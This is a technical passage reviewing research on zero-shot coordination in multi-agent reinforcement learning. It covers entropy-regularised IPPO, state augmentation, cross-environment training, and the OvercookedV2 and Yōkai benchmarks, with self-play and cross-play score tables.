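
A high α makes agents play worse than they know how to. At the resting point of the exact dynamics, each logit equals the action's value divided by α, minus a constant, so that

$$\pi(a) \propto e^{Q(a)/\alpha}$$

At α = 0.05, an action worth 0.05 points less than the best one is 37% as likely to be chosen, while an action worth half a point less is almost never chosen, so the agents make many small mistakes and few large ones. Because a better action always has a higher probability, the greedy version removes these mistakes without changing how the actions rank.

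In the three-action game, each of two conventions earns 2, a clash between them earns −2, and the safe third action always earns 1. The formula gives a threshold for symmetry of α ≈ 1.10. At that value, each agent plays safe 45% of the time and each of the other actions 27% of the time. A team that samples its actions earns 0.70 on average. A greedy team always plays safe and earns 1, both in self-play and with any other greedy team trained at this α.

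The greedy version can also become compatible before the underlying policy is symmetric. At α = 1.0, a team plays its favoured action 48% of the time, the safe one 41% and the remaining one 11%, so greedy teams still earn 2 in self-play and an average of 0 in cross-play. From α ≈ 1.04, the safe action is the most probable. Between 1.04 and 1.10, each team still plays one risky action more often than the other, but its greedy version always plays the safe one.

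Forkel and Foerster found the same pattern in the cat/dog game, where Alice can give up 3 points to show Bob which pet she has seen. They trained 12 pairs at different values of α with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method than PPO. At α = 8.1 and above, except for extremely high values, the greedy Alice revealed the pet, and the greedy Bob would have bailed out if she had only sent a signal. At 7.5, 7.7 and 7.9, Bob still interpreted the signals in a way specific to his pair, but the greedy Alice never sent one. They therefore recommend raising α only to the lowest value at which greedy self-play and greedy cross-play are equal. Raising it further adds noise to training without making the teams more compatible.

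### The sweep in Overcooked

In Overcooked, a second common test, two cooks share a small kitchen and score by making and delivering soup. Forkel and colleagues trained IPPO there at ten values of α up to 0.50, fifty times the usual 0.01, with ten seeds per value. Each run lasted 100 million steps, and for the first half the agents earned extra rewards for intermediate steps toward delivering soup. The network also received the current time step, because the cooks could not otherwise tell when the game was about to end.

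The researchers used 16 seeds per value of α in the standard layout "cramped room". As α increased, cross-play scores approached self-play scores for both sampled and greedy policies, and the greedy policies scored higher in both. The researchers conclude that hyperparameter searches should cover a far wider range of α than they usually do.

A higher α discourages arbitrary conventions. It also leads the cooks into more situations during training, so a new partner is less likely to put them in an unfamiliar one. Either effect would raise cross-play scores, so we cannot tell which one helped from the sweep's Overcooked scores alone.

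A higher α doesn't always hurt self-play either. Wolski and colleagues trained Other-Play agents in Yōkai with three kinds of network, and all three got better self-play scores with α = 0.05 than with α = 0.01.

### Games where no entropy coefficient is enough

Forkel and Foerster also raised the penalty for revealing the pet from 3 points to 8. The best symmetric policy is still to reveal, which now earns 2 points, compared with 1 for bailing out. But no value of α led Alice to prefer revealing. At any α high enough to stop the pair from inventing a signalling code, she preferred to bail out.

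The resting-point formula shows why. If *g* is the probability that Bob guesses a particular animal after a signal, small biases towards a shared code reinforce each other as long as α² is below 200*g*. At the threshold, *g* is about 0.32, so codes form below α ≈ 8.0. This fits the experiment, in which the private readings had vanished at α = 8.1.

At α = 8.0, however, Bob is so random that he guesses correctly only 71% of the time even when he can see the pet. He bails out 23% of the time and names the wrong animal the rest of the time. Revealing therefore earns an average of 6.8 points before its cost. A cost of 3 leaves 3.8 points, well above the 1 point for bailing out, but a cost of 8 leaves −1.2. Alice would reveal at a cost of 8 only if Bob earned more than 9 points on average. That requires α to be below about 4, where the pair would have a signalling code instead. Other-Play and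 Off-Belief Learning both find the better policy in this version.

The greedy version can't fix this, because it keeps a ranking of actions that was correct only for a noisy partner. A greedy Bob would always guess correctly, but Alice learned her values with a Bob who often guessed wrong.

The ten-lever game fails for another reason. Let each agent pull each of the nine 1.0 levers with probability *x* and the 0.9 lever with probability *y*. At the symmetric resting point,

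$$\log\frac{x}{y} = \frac{x - 0.9y}{\alpha}$$

When α is high, both probabilities are near 0.1, which makes the right-hand side positive, so *x* must be larger than *y*. At α = 0.3, each 1.0 lever has a probability of about 10.05% and the 0.9 lever about 9.6%. Increasing α brings the two closer but never reverses their order. Solutions that favour the 0.9 lever exist only below α ≈ 0.2, where conventions on individual 1.0 levers also exist.

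The greedy version therefore never pulls the 0.9 lever, the only choice that would earn 0.9 with a stranger. If it breaks the nine-way tie at random, it earns 0.11 on average. A trained network would almost never have an exact tie, so its greedy version would pull whichever lever was slightly more probable, which brings back the arbitrary convention.

Forkel and Foerster describe the same limit in a game with three actions, where matching on either of the first two earns 3 and matching on the third earns 2. At a high α, the greedy version of the policy mixes the first two actions and earns 1.5 on average, although always choosing the third would earn 2. In their terms, entropy makes agents respect a game's symmetries but not exploit them. Other-Play does both if the symmetries are known.

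The method has also fallen short in larger games. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) reports that the greedy gap in the Card Alignment Game persisted even at α = 100,000, and that in OvercookedV2 greedy cross-play scores matched self-play scores only after self-play scores had dropped substantially. The first result does not contradict the theorem, which applies to exact gradients and to the policy before it is made greedy.

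Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, found a different kind of failure. They built a small kitchen in which two agents share the rewards for collecting onions and putting them in a pot, but each loses 0.2 points for its own moves. They trained 30 IPPO teams with α = 0.1, and in every team one agent did the work while the other avoided moving. When two idle agents from different teams were paired, they achieved little. Changing α did not reliably fix this, and also failed in Tag, where two chasers have to catch a runner.

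In a one-round game from the same paper, a high enough α would end this free-riding. Both players earn 1 if at least one of them works, and each player who works loses 0.4. If the partner works with probability *q*, working earns 0.6 − *q* more than staying idle. At α = 0.2, the game still has two equilibria in which one player does most of the work. At 0.25 or above, the resting-point formula has only one solution, and near that threshold each player works about 55% of the time. The greedy versions of both players then always work, and each earns 0.6 with any such partner.

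The kitchen is a weaker test of the theorem than it may seem, because a Dec-POMDP requires all agents to maximise the same reward, and the private costs make their rewards differ. Tag is closer to a Dec-POMDP, since the chasers share their reward and train against a fixed runner. The theorem implies that a high enough α would give a tabular team a single symmetric policy in Tag too, but not that this policy would be effective at catching the runner.

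Qu and colleagues instead train each agent with an adversary that takes the partner's place. The adversary tries to lower the agent's reward but is penalised for straying from what the real partner does, so the agent learns not to depend on its partner's effort. In the kitchen, this ended the free-riding and raised scores in both self-play and cross-play. In Tag, it slightly lowered self-play scores. They also report better cross-play than IPPO in a reduced Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. However, both methods used α = 0.001 and memoryless networks in that game, so the comparison does not test IPPO at the settings that worked for Forkel and Foerster.

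## Overcooked: unfamiliar states or incompatible conventions

The α sweep in Overcooked did not show whether the cooks did better with new partners because they had fewer arbitrary conventions or because they had encountered more situations in training. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to isolate the effect of encountering more situations. They argue that most cross-play failure in this game comes from poor state coverage, meaning that an agent acts badly when a new partner creates situations it did not encounter in training.

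### Two cooks who see the whole kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, based the Overcooked benchmark on the video game of the same name. Two cooks move around a small grid of floor tiles and counters. On each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever it is facing, for example to pick up an onion or put it down. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, take it out with a dish and carry it to a serving counter. They share a reward of 20 points for each soup they serve. The researchers scored games of 400 steps.

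Most studies use the same five layouts:

- Cramped Room is one small room where the cooks easily bump into each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a separate half of the kitchen, and some jobs are quicker in one half than in the other.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop, and the cooks have to travel between its bottom left and top right corners.
- Forced Coordination also separates the cooks, but neither can serve a soup alone, so they have to pass items over a counter.
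- Counter Circuit is a larger loop around a long counter. Passing onions over the counter saves carrying them all the way round.

Both cooks see the whole kitchen, including where the other is and what it is holding. Unlike a Hanabi player, a cook has no private information to pass on, so the team gains little from a signalling code. Gessler and colleagues add that each cook can work out all the best joint plans from the current state alone and carry out its own part of one of them. Two such cooks fail only if they choose plans that clash immediately.

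The original game also starts every episode from the same positions and has no chance events, so a team can reach the best possible score by memorising a fixed sequence of moves. Training therefore does little to teach the cooks how to act in situations outside that sequence.

However, full visibility does not rule out conventions. The drivers in the road game have no hidden information either, and half of all pairings across runs still crash. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example. Four agents start on the same tile of a 5 × 5 grid and have to reach four different goals. They all see everything, but there are 24 ways to assign them to the goals. Covering all four goals earns 10 points per step, and covering only one earns 1. IPPO teams scored 990 in self-play but only 77 in cross-play, an average of less than 1 point per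 step. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether Overcooked resembles this game.

### The Button Game

Gessler and colleagues first show that a large SP–XP gap can arise with no conflict between conventions at all. Their Button Game changes the cat/dog game so that Alice cannot help revealing the answer. She sees a cat or a dog and presses one of *N* buttons, which lights one of 2*N* bulbs. If she presses button *a*, the bulb that lights up is

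$$2a + \text{pet}, \qquad \text{pet} = 0 \text{ for a cat},\ 1 \text{ for a dog}$$

Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. A correct guess scores 10 points and a wrong one scores −10. An even-numbered bulb always means a cat and an odd-numbered bulb always means a dog, whichever button Alice chose.

The researchers trained ten pairs with independent Q-learning rather than PPO. The pairs succeeded in self-play but failed with partners from other runs, because each Bob had little practice with bulbs his own Alice rarely lit. In a pair that has settled on button 3, for example, Bob sees mostly bulbs 6 and 7. If another team's Alice lights bulb 12 and he guesses at random, he earns 0 on average. The researchers also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. This Bob had practised with every bulb, and he got a perfect score with every Alice.

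More practice would not have helped Bob in the original cat/dog game, because the same signal means "cat" to one Alice and "dog" to another, and he has only one guess. Wider training can in principle find a single policy that does well with all the partners in question, but only if one exists. Such a policy exists in the Button Game but not in the one-round road game. Overcooked is harder to classify because a game lasts hundreds of steps, which leaves time to see what a partner is doing and respond.

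### Starting from other teams' situations

For each of the five layouts, Gessler and colleagues trained ten IPPO teams in the ordinary way, each with its own seed. The two cooks in a team shared one set of weights, and their network had no memory. The entropy coefficient α was 0.04, and training lasted 10 million steps. The researchers then trained ten more teams per layout as follows:

1. Let the cooks play in every pairing of the ten teams, and store every tenth state of these games in a shared buffer.
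2. Train each team in self-play, but start every episode from a state drawn at random from the buffer.
3. Repeat both steps for ten rounds, with the same total amount of training as before.

A cook in one of these teams might start an episode in a corner, holding an onion, with a half-full pot behind it, a position that only two mismatched cooks had reached. It then plays on with its own teammate. No cook ever learns alongside a partner from another team, and Gessler and colleagues think this prevents the teams from forming shared conventions.

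The table gives average scores over 500 games per pairing. Because of rounding, a gap can differ by a point from the scores shown:

| Layout | Ordinary SP | Ordinary XP | Gap | Augmented SP | Augmented XP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
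| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

In two layouts, mixed pairs did almost as well as partners trained together, even without augmentation. In the other three, some mixed pairs trained without augmentation matched partners trained together, while others hardly delivered a soup. After augmentation, no pairing failed completely. In Counter Circuit, a mixed pair went from about three soups per game to seven.

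The result is clearest in Forced Coordination, where augmentation removed 87% of the gap without changing the self-play score. This layout probably works much like the Button Game. A team may get used to passing onions at one spot on the counter, so its cooks may never have seen an onion at another spot. But the onion is just as visible and useful there, so a cook that has practised with onions in both places can work with either kind of partner.

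### What the experiment separates

Augmentation removed only 58% of the gap in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original gap was largely due to limited state coverage, but this is questionable for Coordination Ring, where 60% of the gap remained.

Part of the remaining 71 points comes from better self-play. The ordinary teams all scored between 200 and 220 with their own partners. About half of the augmented teams did the same, while some found faster routines worth around 300. The average mixed pair earned 198, nearly as much as the slower teams earned in self-play, so it gained nothing from the faster routines. The scores don't show whether these routines depend on a partner who also follows them, which would make them conventions in the ordinary sense, or just require more practice than ten rounds provided.

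The conflict in this layout probably comes from the direction of travel. Carroll and colleagues noticed that their self-play agents usually expected movement around the ring to go in one direction, either clockwise or counterclockwise, for a given part of the task. Two cooks that meet head-on in a narrow corridor face much the same problem as the drivers on the unmarked road, but the cooks can try again on the next step, and one that gives way loses only a little time.

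Kang and colleagues provide evidence that one policy can cope with this conflict. Their method, State-Blocked Coordination, also uses IPPO, but an agent spends half its practice games with partners that are penalised for coming near certain states and so have to find other routes through the kitchen. Teams trained this way scored 333 in self-play and 316 in cross-play in Coordination Ring. Without the penalised partners, cross-play fell to 98, even though the agents still practised with copies of themselves that sometimes moved at random. Agents trained with the full method also did well with partners from several other training methods, so the high cross-play score is probably not due only to all runs choosing the same direction.

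This suggests a limit of the augmentation experiment. The buffer contains states, which show where a foreign cook stands but not how it will behave next. A clockwise team may begin an episode facing the wrong way, but both cooks then turn around and continue clockwise, so neither learns how to respond to a partner that keeps going the other way. A gap that remains after augmentation can therefore come from partner behaviour that the cooks never experienced, even if no state was new to them.

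The method has a second weakness that makes its successes harder to interpret. All ten teams draw from one buffer, so their training runs are no longer independent. Suppose six of the ten teams happen to go clockwise. Clockwise situations then make up most of the buffer, every team gets extra practice with them, and over ten rounds the other four could switch. Cross-play would improve because the teams had come to share a convention. No two teams learned together, as Gessler and colleagues say, but the buffer still passes information between runs that designers training separately could not exchange.

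A cleaner test would give each run its own buffer, filled by extra teams that only that run's designer had trained. Muglich and colleagues set up their simulated designers this way when they learned symmetries for Hanabi. If cross-play improved as much with separate buffers as with a shared one, shared information could not be the cause. Sharing probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, since the Button Game shows that practice in more states can be enough on its own.

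The size of the gap also depends on how the teams train. Kang and colleagues ran IPPO on the same five layouts, also with ten seeds, and found a gap of 66 in Cramped Room, where Gessler and colleagues found 2. In Forced Coordination, Kang and colleagues' cross-play average was 10, compared with 138 for Gessler and colleagues, although self-play was about 200 in both studies. Kang and colleagues used an α of 0.01 instead of 0.04, a network with memory, and three times as many training steps. The α sweep makes the lower α a plausible cause, but nobody has varied these settings one at a time. Gessler and colleagues attribute their small gap in Cramped Room to its few good strategies, but that alone would not explain why the gap was much larger under Kang and colleagues' settings.

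### How a division of labour creates unfamiliar states

The two explanations also overlap, because a convention determines which states a team meets. *PopGen* (2026) gives an example from a version of Overcooked in which the cooks have to start the pot themselves. The paper pairs a self-play cook with scripted partners that each do only part of the work. The self-play cook specialised in plating, which means fetching dishes and serving finished soup. It served 5.55 soups per game with a partner that filled and started the pots, but when its partner already fetched dishes and served, it put no onions in the pot and did almost nothing. A cook trained with a varied population of partners added about five onions per game in the same situation.

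The convention here is a division of labour. A plating cook's own teammate always fills the pot, so the cook rarely sees a kitchen where filling it is the only useful thing left to do. When two plating cooks meet, the failure can be correctly described as either a clash of roles or an unfamiliar state. Unlike the two codes in the cat/dog game, the roles are not mutually exclusive, because a cook that knew both jobs could look at the pot and do the one that was needed.

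Carroll and colleagues considered the state-coverage explanation in 2019 and thought it unlikely, partly because of results from a planning program that needed no training. At every step, the program calculated a near-optimal plan for both cooks from the current state, made its first move, and then planned again, so no state could be unfamiliar to it. It still did far worse with a model that imitated human play than with a copy of itself, in the two layouts where the calculation was feasible. Much of the loss seemed to occur because the plans assumed a partner that moved more efficiently than the imitation model did. A wrong assumption about the partner can therefore hurt performance even with complete state coverage. But the imitation model was also a weaker player, so this comparison differs from cross-play between equally skilled teams.

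The same paper suggested training a single agent to work in arbitrary kitchens, an experiment that might support the other explanation. The agent would encounter many more states, and self-play might then have to produce more general ways of cooperating.

### Training one pair across many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, carried out this idea. They train one policy by self-play with IPPO but change the kitchen from episode to episode. If *S*(π, π, *m*) is the score that the policy π earns with a copy of itself in kitchen *m*, training maximises the average over all kitchens the program can generate:

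$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\left[S(\pi, \pi, m)\right]$$

The partner is always a copy, so any improvement in cross-play has to come from the variety of kitchens.

Jha and colleagues first tried the new method on a small grid. Two agents start on opposite sides. Both earn 3 points for each step they stand on different green tiles, and lose 1 point every step. In the fixed version, the two green tiles are equally far from both agents, so each IPPO run settles on its own assignment, such as "red goes up, blue goes down", and cross-play is poor. The new method trained on random positions that excluded the fixed version, but still scored 0.931 on it in cross-play, compared with 0.955 for two perfectly coordinated agents. The difference amounts to a delay of one to two steps in a 100-step game.

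Random positions may help because they usually break the tie. If one green tile is closer to red and the other closer to blue, each agent should go to the nearer one, and this rule holds in every training run. An agent that has learned this rule can fall back on watching its partner when the distances are equal. An agent trained only on the fixed version never has a reason to compare distances.

For Overcooked, the program builds each kitchen in these steps:

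1. Take the walls of one of the five standard layouts and remove everything else.
2. Place an onion pile, a dish pile, a pot and a serving counter where a cook can reach them.
3. Add a second set of these objects on any free walls.
4. Place the cooks at random, one in each half if the layout is divided.
5. Rotate the kitchen by 90 degrees half of the time.
6. Discard the result if its objects match one of the kitchens reserved for testing.

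This gives up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens, none of which are among the five standard ones. The researchers trained six seeds per method for three billion steps each. They compared the new method with ordinary IPPO and with two methods that vary the partner. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with frozen self-play agents from several seeds and stages of training, while E3T makes the partner act partly at random and trains the agent to predict the partner's moves.

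Agents trained across kitchens averaged about 131 in cross-play on the five standard layouts, more than any other method, even though the other methods had trained on those layouts. On 100 other new kitchens, fictitious co-play and E3T scored 0. The result does not depend on a large entropy bonus, because α was only 0.005. Another 100 million steps of self-play on one standard layout raised the agents' cross-play scores there but made them worse in the 100 new kitchens.

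The researchers also looked at where agents spent their time in Counter Circuit. One IPPO team had learned to circle clockwise, with the cook at the top doing more of the work, while another circled counterclockwise, with the cook at the bottom doing more. Cooks from the two teams played badly together. An agent trained across kitchens could work with cooks from both teams. It moved over more of the floor and spent most of its time near the pots, onions, dishes and serving counter.

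Kang and colleagues later ran the method themselves, also for three billion steps, and their results are more mixed. The table shows self-play and then cross-play scores from their study:

| Layout | IPPO | Trained across kitchens | State-Blocked Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 221 / 219 | 257 / 256 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 500 / 499 | 283 / 251 | 500 / 493 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 203 / 175 | 333 / 316 |
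| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 112 / 81 | 193 / 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 82 / 52 | 246 / 168 |

Agents trained across kitchens beat IPPO in cross-play on four of the five layouts, and the gap between their self-play and cross-play scores was 32 points or less on every layout. But they scored lower than IPPO in self-play on all five. In Counter Circuit, this drop accounts for part of the smaller gap. The lower scores may be partly due to too little training, since Jha and colleagues report that their own agents were still improving after three billion steps.

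Varied kitchens do not stop agents from forming habits either. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained eight agents across generated kitchens and compared what they did in the same states. In Coordination Ring, when a cook stood in the bottom left corner with an onion and faced upwards, some agents went up, which starts a clockwise trip, and others went right, which starts a counterclockwise one. To measure such disagreement overall, the researchers calculated

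$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[H(\bar\pi(\cdot \mid s)) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} H(\pi_j(\cdot \mid s))\right]$$

where *H* is entropy and $\bar\pi$ is the average of the *N* agents' policies. The value is 0 if all agents choose their actions with the same probabilities, and it rises as they diverge. In Coordination Ring it was 0.245 for agents trained across kitchens, against 0.384 for the population used in fictitious co-play. Averaged over all five layouts, the figures were almost equal, at 0.299 and 0.309. Different preferences need not lead to failure, because a cook that prefers clockwise may still know how to follow a partner going the other way. This would explain how agents trained across kitchens can disagree about as much as single-layout agents and still play better together.

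In another game from the same paper, two agents must go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained on many goal positions handled new positions well, but their scores dropped when they were paired with partners from other training runs. So varied surroundings alone did not prevent incompatible conventions in a game that rewards matching.

Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second stage, in which a new agent practises across many kitchens with a frozen population of agents that had also trained across kitchens. The new agent also learns to predict the next state, which requires it to anticipate what its partner will do. These agents outscored the first-stage method in cross-play on the five standard layouts and on 100 new kitchens. The prediction task seems to matter, because cross-play scores fell when Zhang and colleagues removed it. Jha and colleagues had tried a simpler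 combination, E3T across generated kitchens, and cross-play scores on the standard layouts fell from about 131 to 28. They suspect that the noisy partners made learning too difficult for their network size and training length.

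## OvercookedV2 and Yōkai: benchmarks built to require coordination

In Overcooked, training on a wider range of situations removes much of the failure to coordinate with new partners, so a good cross-play score may only mean that an agent has seen many situations. Gessler and colleagues concluded that the game is unsuitable for comparing zero-shot coordination (ZSC) methods and built a successor, OvercookedV2, in which the cooks have to pass on information. Hanabi has become too easy because high-entropy IPPO now scores almost the same in cross-play as in self-play. To replace it, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) adapted another card game in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*.

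### What OvercookedV2 changes

In OvercookedV2, each cook sees only the tiles within a set distance. A team could still avoid communicating by memorising one sequence of moves, as in the original game, so the new version also draws a random recipe of three ingredients and shows it on a display that only a nearby cook can read. The team earns a reward for delivering the right soup and can lose points for delivering the wrong one. The program can also draw a new recipe after each correct delivery and start the cooks in random places.

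A cook who has read the recipe can signal it to its partner by putting an ingredient on a counter or moving in a particular pattern, but such signals mean only what the two cooks have come to use them for. In some layouts, the cook can also press a button that reveals the recipe for a few steps. Pressing it deducts points, but the signal is grounded, because the recipe appears whatever the partner believes about the cook who pressed the button.

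The benchmark has three kinds of layout, each in a simple and a larger version:

- Grounded Coordination stretches the cat/dog game over a whole episode. One cook can read the recipe and the other has to make the soup. The informed cook can pay for the button or use a free signal.
- Test-Time Protocol Formation has no button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct.
- Demo Cook has neither a button nor this feedback. The uninformed cook has to work out the recipe from what its partner does, such as which ingredient it puts in the pot.

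In the Test-Time layouts, two strangers can succeed only by building a code as they play, and to do that they must use feedback in compatible ways. Suppose the informed cook puts an onion on the left counter and its partner guesses which soup this means. If the delivery is correct, both can keep using the signal that way. If it is wrong, either the informed cook could change the signal or its partner could change how it reads it, but if both change, they will be wrong again. Treutlein and colleagues found the same difficulty in their two-round lever game, where players who had matched could either repeat their choice or switch.

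### What happened in the new kitchens

Gessler and colleagues compared four training methods with ten seeds each, using a network with memory. Besides ordinary self-play, the methods included state augmentation, which starts episodes from situations other teams have reached, and Other-Play, which gave each cook private names for the recipe ingredients.

The fourth method, fictitious co-play, trains a new agent to play with frozen copies of self-play teams, saved at several points during training. The early copies play poorly and the late ones play well, so the new agent plays with partners that differ in both skill and conventions.

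Each cell gives the average self-play score and then the average cross-play score:

| Layout | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-Play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
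| Test-Time Wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
| Demo Cook Wide | ≈180 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

A negative score means that a pair lost more points than it earned. In recordings of the games, self-play cooks often signalled by placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With a partner from another run, some cooks stopped working altogether, and others kept delivering the wrong soup. Results varied widely between pairings. In Grounded Coordination Simple, cross-play scores averaged −55, with a standard deviation of 124.

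State augmentation helped a little in Grounded Coordination Simple and not at all in the Ring version. In the original layouts, no pairing failed completely after the same treatment. This supports Gessler and colleagues' view that the new layouts test more than state coverage, since an agent may have seen an onion on the counter many times in training and still not know what a partner from another team means by putting it there.

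The exception is Demo Cook Simple, where state augmentation raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112. The signal in this layout is also part of the soup, so the informed cook has a reason to put the right ingredient in the pot whatever its team's conventions are. A partner trained on many half-filled pots can probably use that clue, just as a well-practised Bob can read any bulb in the Button Game.

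Other-Play raised cross-play scores in every layout, but scores in four of the six were still close to zero. Private ingredient names prevent some codes. However, "cook what I put on the counter" and "cook the other one" both still work under any renaming of the ingredients, so two runs could learn opposite rules.

Fictitious co-play was the only method with a positive cross-play score everywhere, but the small gaps between its self-play and cross-play scores are partly due to poor play. In Demo Cook Simple, it scored 22 in self-play and 1 in cross-play. Gessler and colleagues suggest that its self-play scores are low because the agents trained with the frozen population and never with copies of themselves. They also used a fairly small population.

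The table does not include a grounded team that presses the button, so it is unclear how much a pair of strangers could score after the penalty for pressing it. Gessler and colleagues expect Off-Belief Learning to find this solution in the Grounded Coordination layouts and to struggle in the Test-Time ones, but they did not run it.

Some of the difficulty may also come from how agents observe the kitchen. The original version places each cook's view on a map of the whole kitchen and fills the rest with zeros. With this map, agents formed extra conventions tied to fixed positions. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* centred the view on the cook and repeated Other-Play on Demo Cook Simple, reaching 116.8 in cross-play instead of 47. Plain IPPO reached 104.2 with the centred view, compared with 36 for self-play in the original experiment, although other training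 settings also differed.

### Yōkai: moving cards and doubtful hints

In Yōkai, two to four players try to group face-down cards by colour. The smaller version has nine cards in three colours, laid out in a square, and the full game has 16 cards in four colours. A turn has four steps:

1. Look privately at one card.
2. Look privately at another.
3. Move a card, keeping all the cards connected along their sides.
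4. Turn over a hint card, or place a hint that is already face up on one of the cards.

The players win if the cards of each colour form one connected group at the end. Nobody can talk, and players learn much of what they know by watching each other. Suppose Bob remembers that a certain card is blue. Alice looks at two cards and moves the blue one next to a card Bob has never seen. Bob can infer that this card is probably blue too. The inference depends on Alice's habits, because the rules allow her to put any two cards together.

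Hints can be unreliable for the same reason. A Yōkai hint card shows one or more colours, and a player may place it on any card that has no hint yet, even one of a different colour. In Hanabi a hint is always true, so it gives the partner some information even if the sender's conventions are unfamiliar. A hinted Yōkai card also can't be moved or looked at again, so one bad hint can make the game impossible to win.

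Instead of looking at cards, a player can end the game at the start of a turn. If the cards are correctly grouped, the score is

$$S = 5N_{\text{face down}} + 2N_{\text{not placed}} + N_{\text{correct}} - N_{\text{wrong}}$$

The first two terms count the hint cards still face down and those turned over but not yet placed. The last two count the correct and wrong hints on the board. With two players and nine cards there are four hint cards, so a game lasts at most eight turns, or 32 steps. A pair that places all four hints correctly and wins at the end gets 4 points. With three correct hints and one card still face down, it gets 8. If the pair stops while a colour is still split, it loses the game and gets nothing. (During training, a loss costs a few points.)

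A pair that is certain to win 4 points at the end should therefore stop early for 8 points only if it is more than 50% sure that the cards are already grouped. To judge this, a player has to know how far it can trust what it infers from its partner's moves.

### High-entropy IPPO, Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning in Yōkai

Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained 12 seeds per method for a billion steps each. To separate coordination from memory, they let agents keep seeing the colour of every card they had already looked at, even after someone moved it. High-entropy IPPO used α = 0.07, and Other-Play renamed the colours and rotated the grid. Besides the score, the researchers recorded successful early endings, the share of all games that a team ended early and won. The last column gives the share of early endings that were wins. These are the results for two players and nine cards:

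| Method | SP score | XP score | SP successful early endings | XP successful early endings | XP early endings that won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 7.5 | 1.6 | 89% | 18% | 50% |
| High-entropy IPPO | 7.5 | 4.1 | 95% | 50% | 69% |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 84% | 63% | 83% |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 68% | 43% | 76% |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 77% | 53% | 78% |
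| Off-Belief Learning, level 5 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 80% | 47% | 75% |

With their own partners, IPPO agents usually stopped the game around the start of the seventh turn, which fits their average score of about 8. With partners from other runs, they stopped less often, and half of those stops were wrong. Their cross-play score was 1.6, well below the 4 points a team gets for placing every hint correctly and winning at the end. The same agents play well with their own partners, so the lower score comes from the change of partner.

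Five people aged 24 to 28 played 25 games without the memory aid and averaged 5.7 points, more than any method scored in cross-play. They ended 65% of their games early and won all of those. The sample is far too small to give a reliable human score.

The methods also rank differently than in Hanabi, where high-entropy IPPO had the highest cross-play scores, followed by Off-Belief Learning and then Other-Play. In Yōkai, Other-Play came first, high-entropy IPPO second and Off-Belief Learning last. The change at the top is uncertain, because high-entropy IPPO's score of 4.1 has a standard error of 0.8, which is larger than the gap between the two methods. It is much clearer that Off-Belief Learning fell behind Other-Play, and that all three methods lost a large part of their self-play score in cross-play, whereas at their best in Hanabi they lost very little.

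Off-Belief Learning probably suffers from the lack of truthful hints. At level 1, the agent interprets past moves as if a random player had made them. A random player's hints and moves reveal almost nothing about Yōkai's hidden colours, so the agent has to rely on the cards it has seen itself. Higher levels raised self-play scores, while cross-play scores rose and fell without a clear pattern. In theory, each level has only one solution, so separate runs should agree. The gap between self-play and cross-play must therefore come from the approximations used in practice, such as the network that guesses the hidden cards. Ruhdorfer and colleagues don't settle the cause. The method also needs more compute in Yōkai than in two-player Hanabi, because it has to simulate eight steps ahead instead of two.

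Other-Play's results depended heavily on which symmetries it used. Renaming only the colours gave 7.6 in self-play and 2.1 in cross-play, little better than plain IPPO. Rotating only the grid gave 6.4 and 4.8, the same cross-play score as using both. Many of the harmful conventions were therefore probably about positions on the grid. For example, "build the first group in the top left corner" works with any colour names but fails if the partner sees the grid rotated. The researchers did not include mirroring, which also leaves the rules unchanged, so some habits about left and right may have remained.

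### When a closed gap means that learning has failed

High-entropy IPPO had worked in Hanabi because α could be raised until separate runs agreed, while the greedy versions of the policies still played well. Forkel and colleagues tried the same method in two-player Yōkai with 16 seeds per value of α. The gap closed only when α was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well, and the greedy versions recovered little of the lost performance. The researchers note that other settings might do better.

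The cause may be similar to the one in the cat/dog game when revealing carries a large penalty. Ending early is worthwhile only if the partner's moves reliably indicate the cards. Below a certain α, the pair develops private conventions, and above it the partner acts too randomly for its moves to be trusted.

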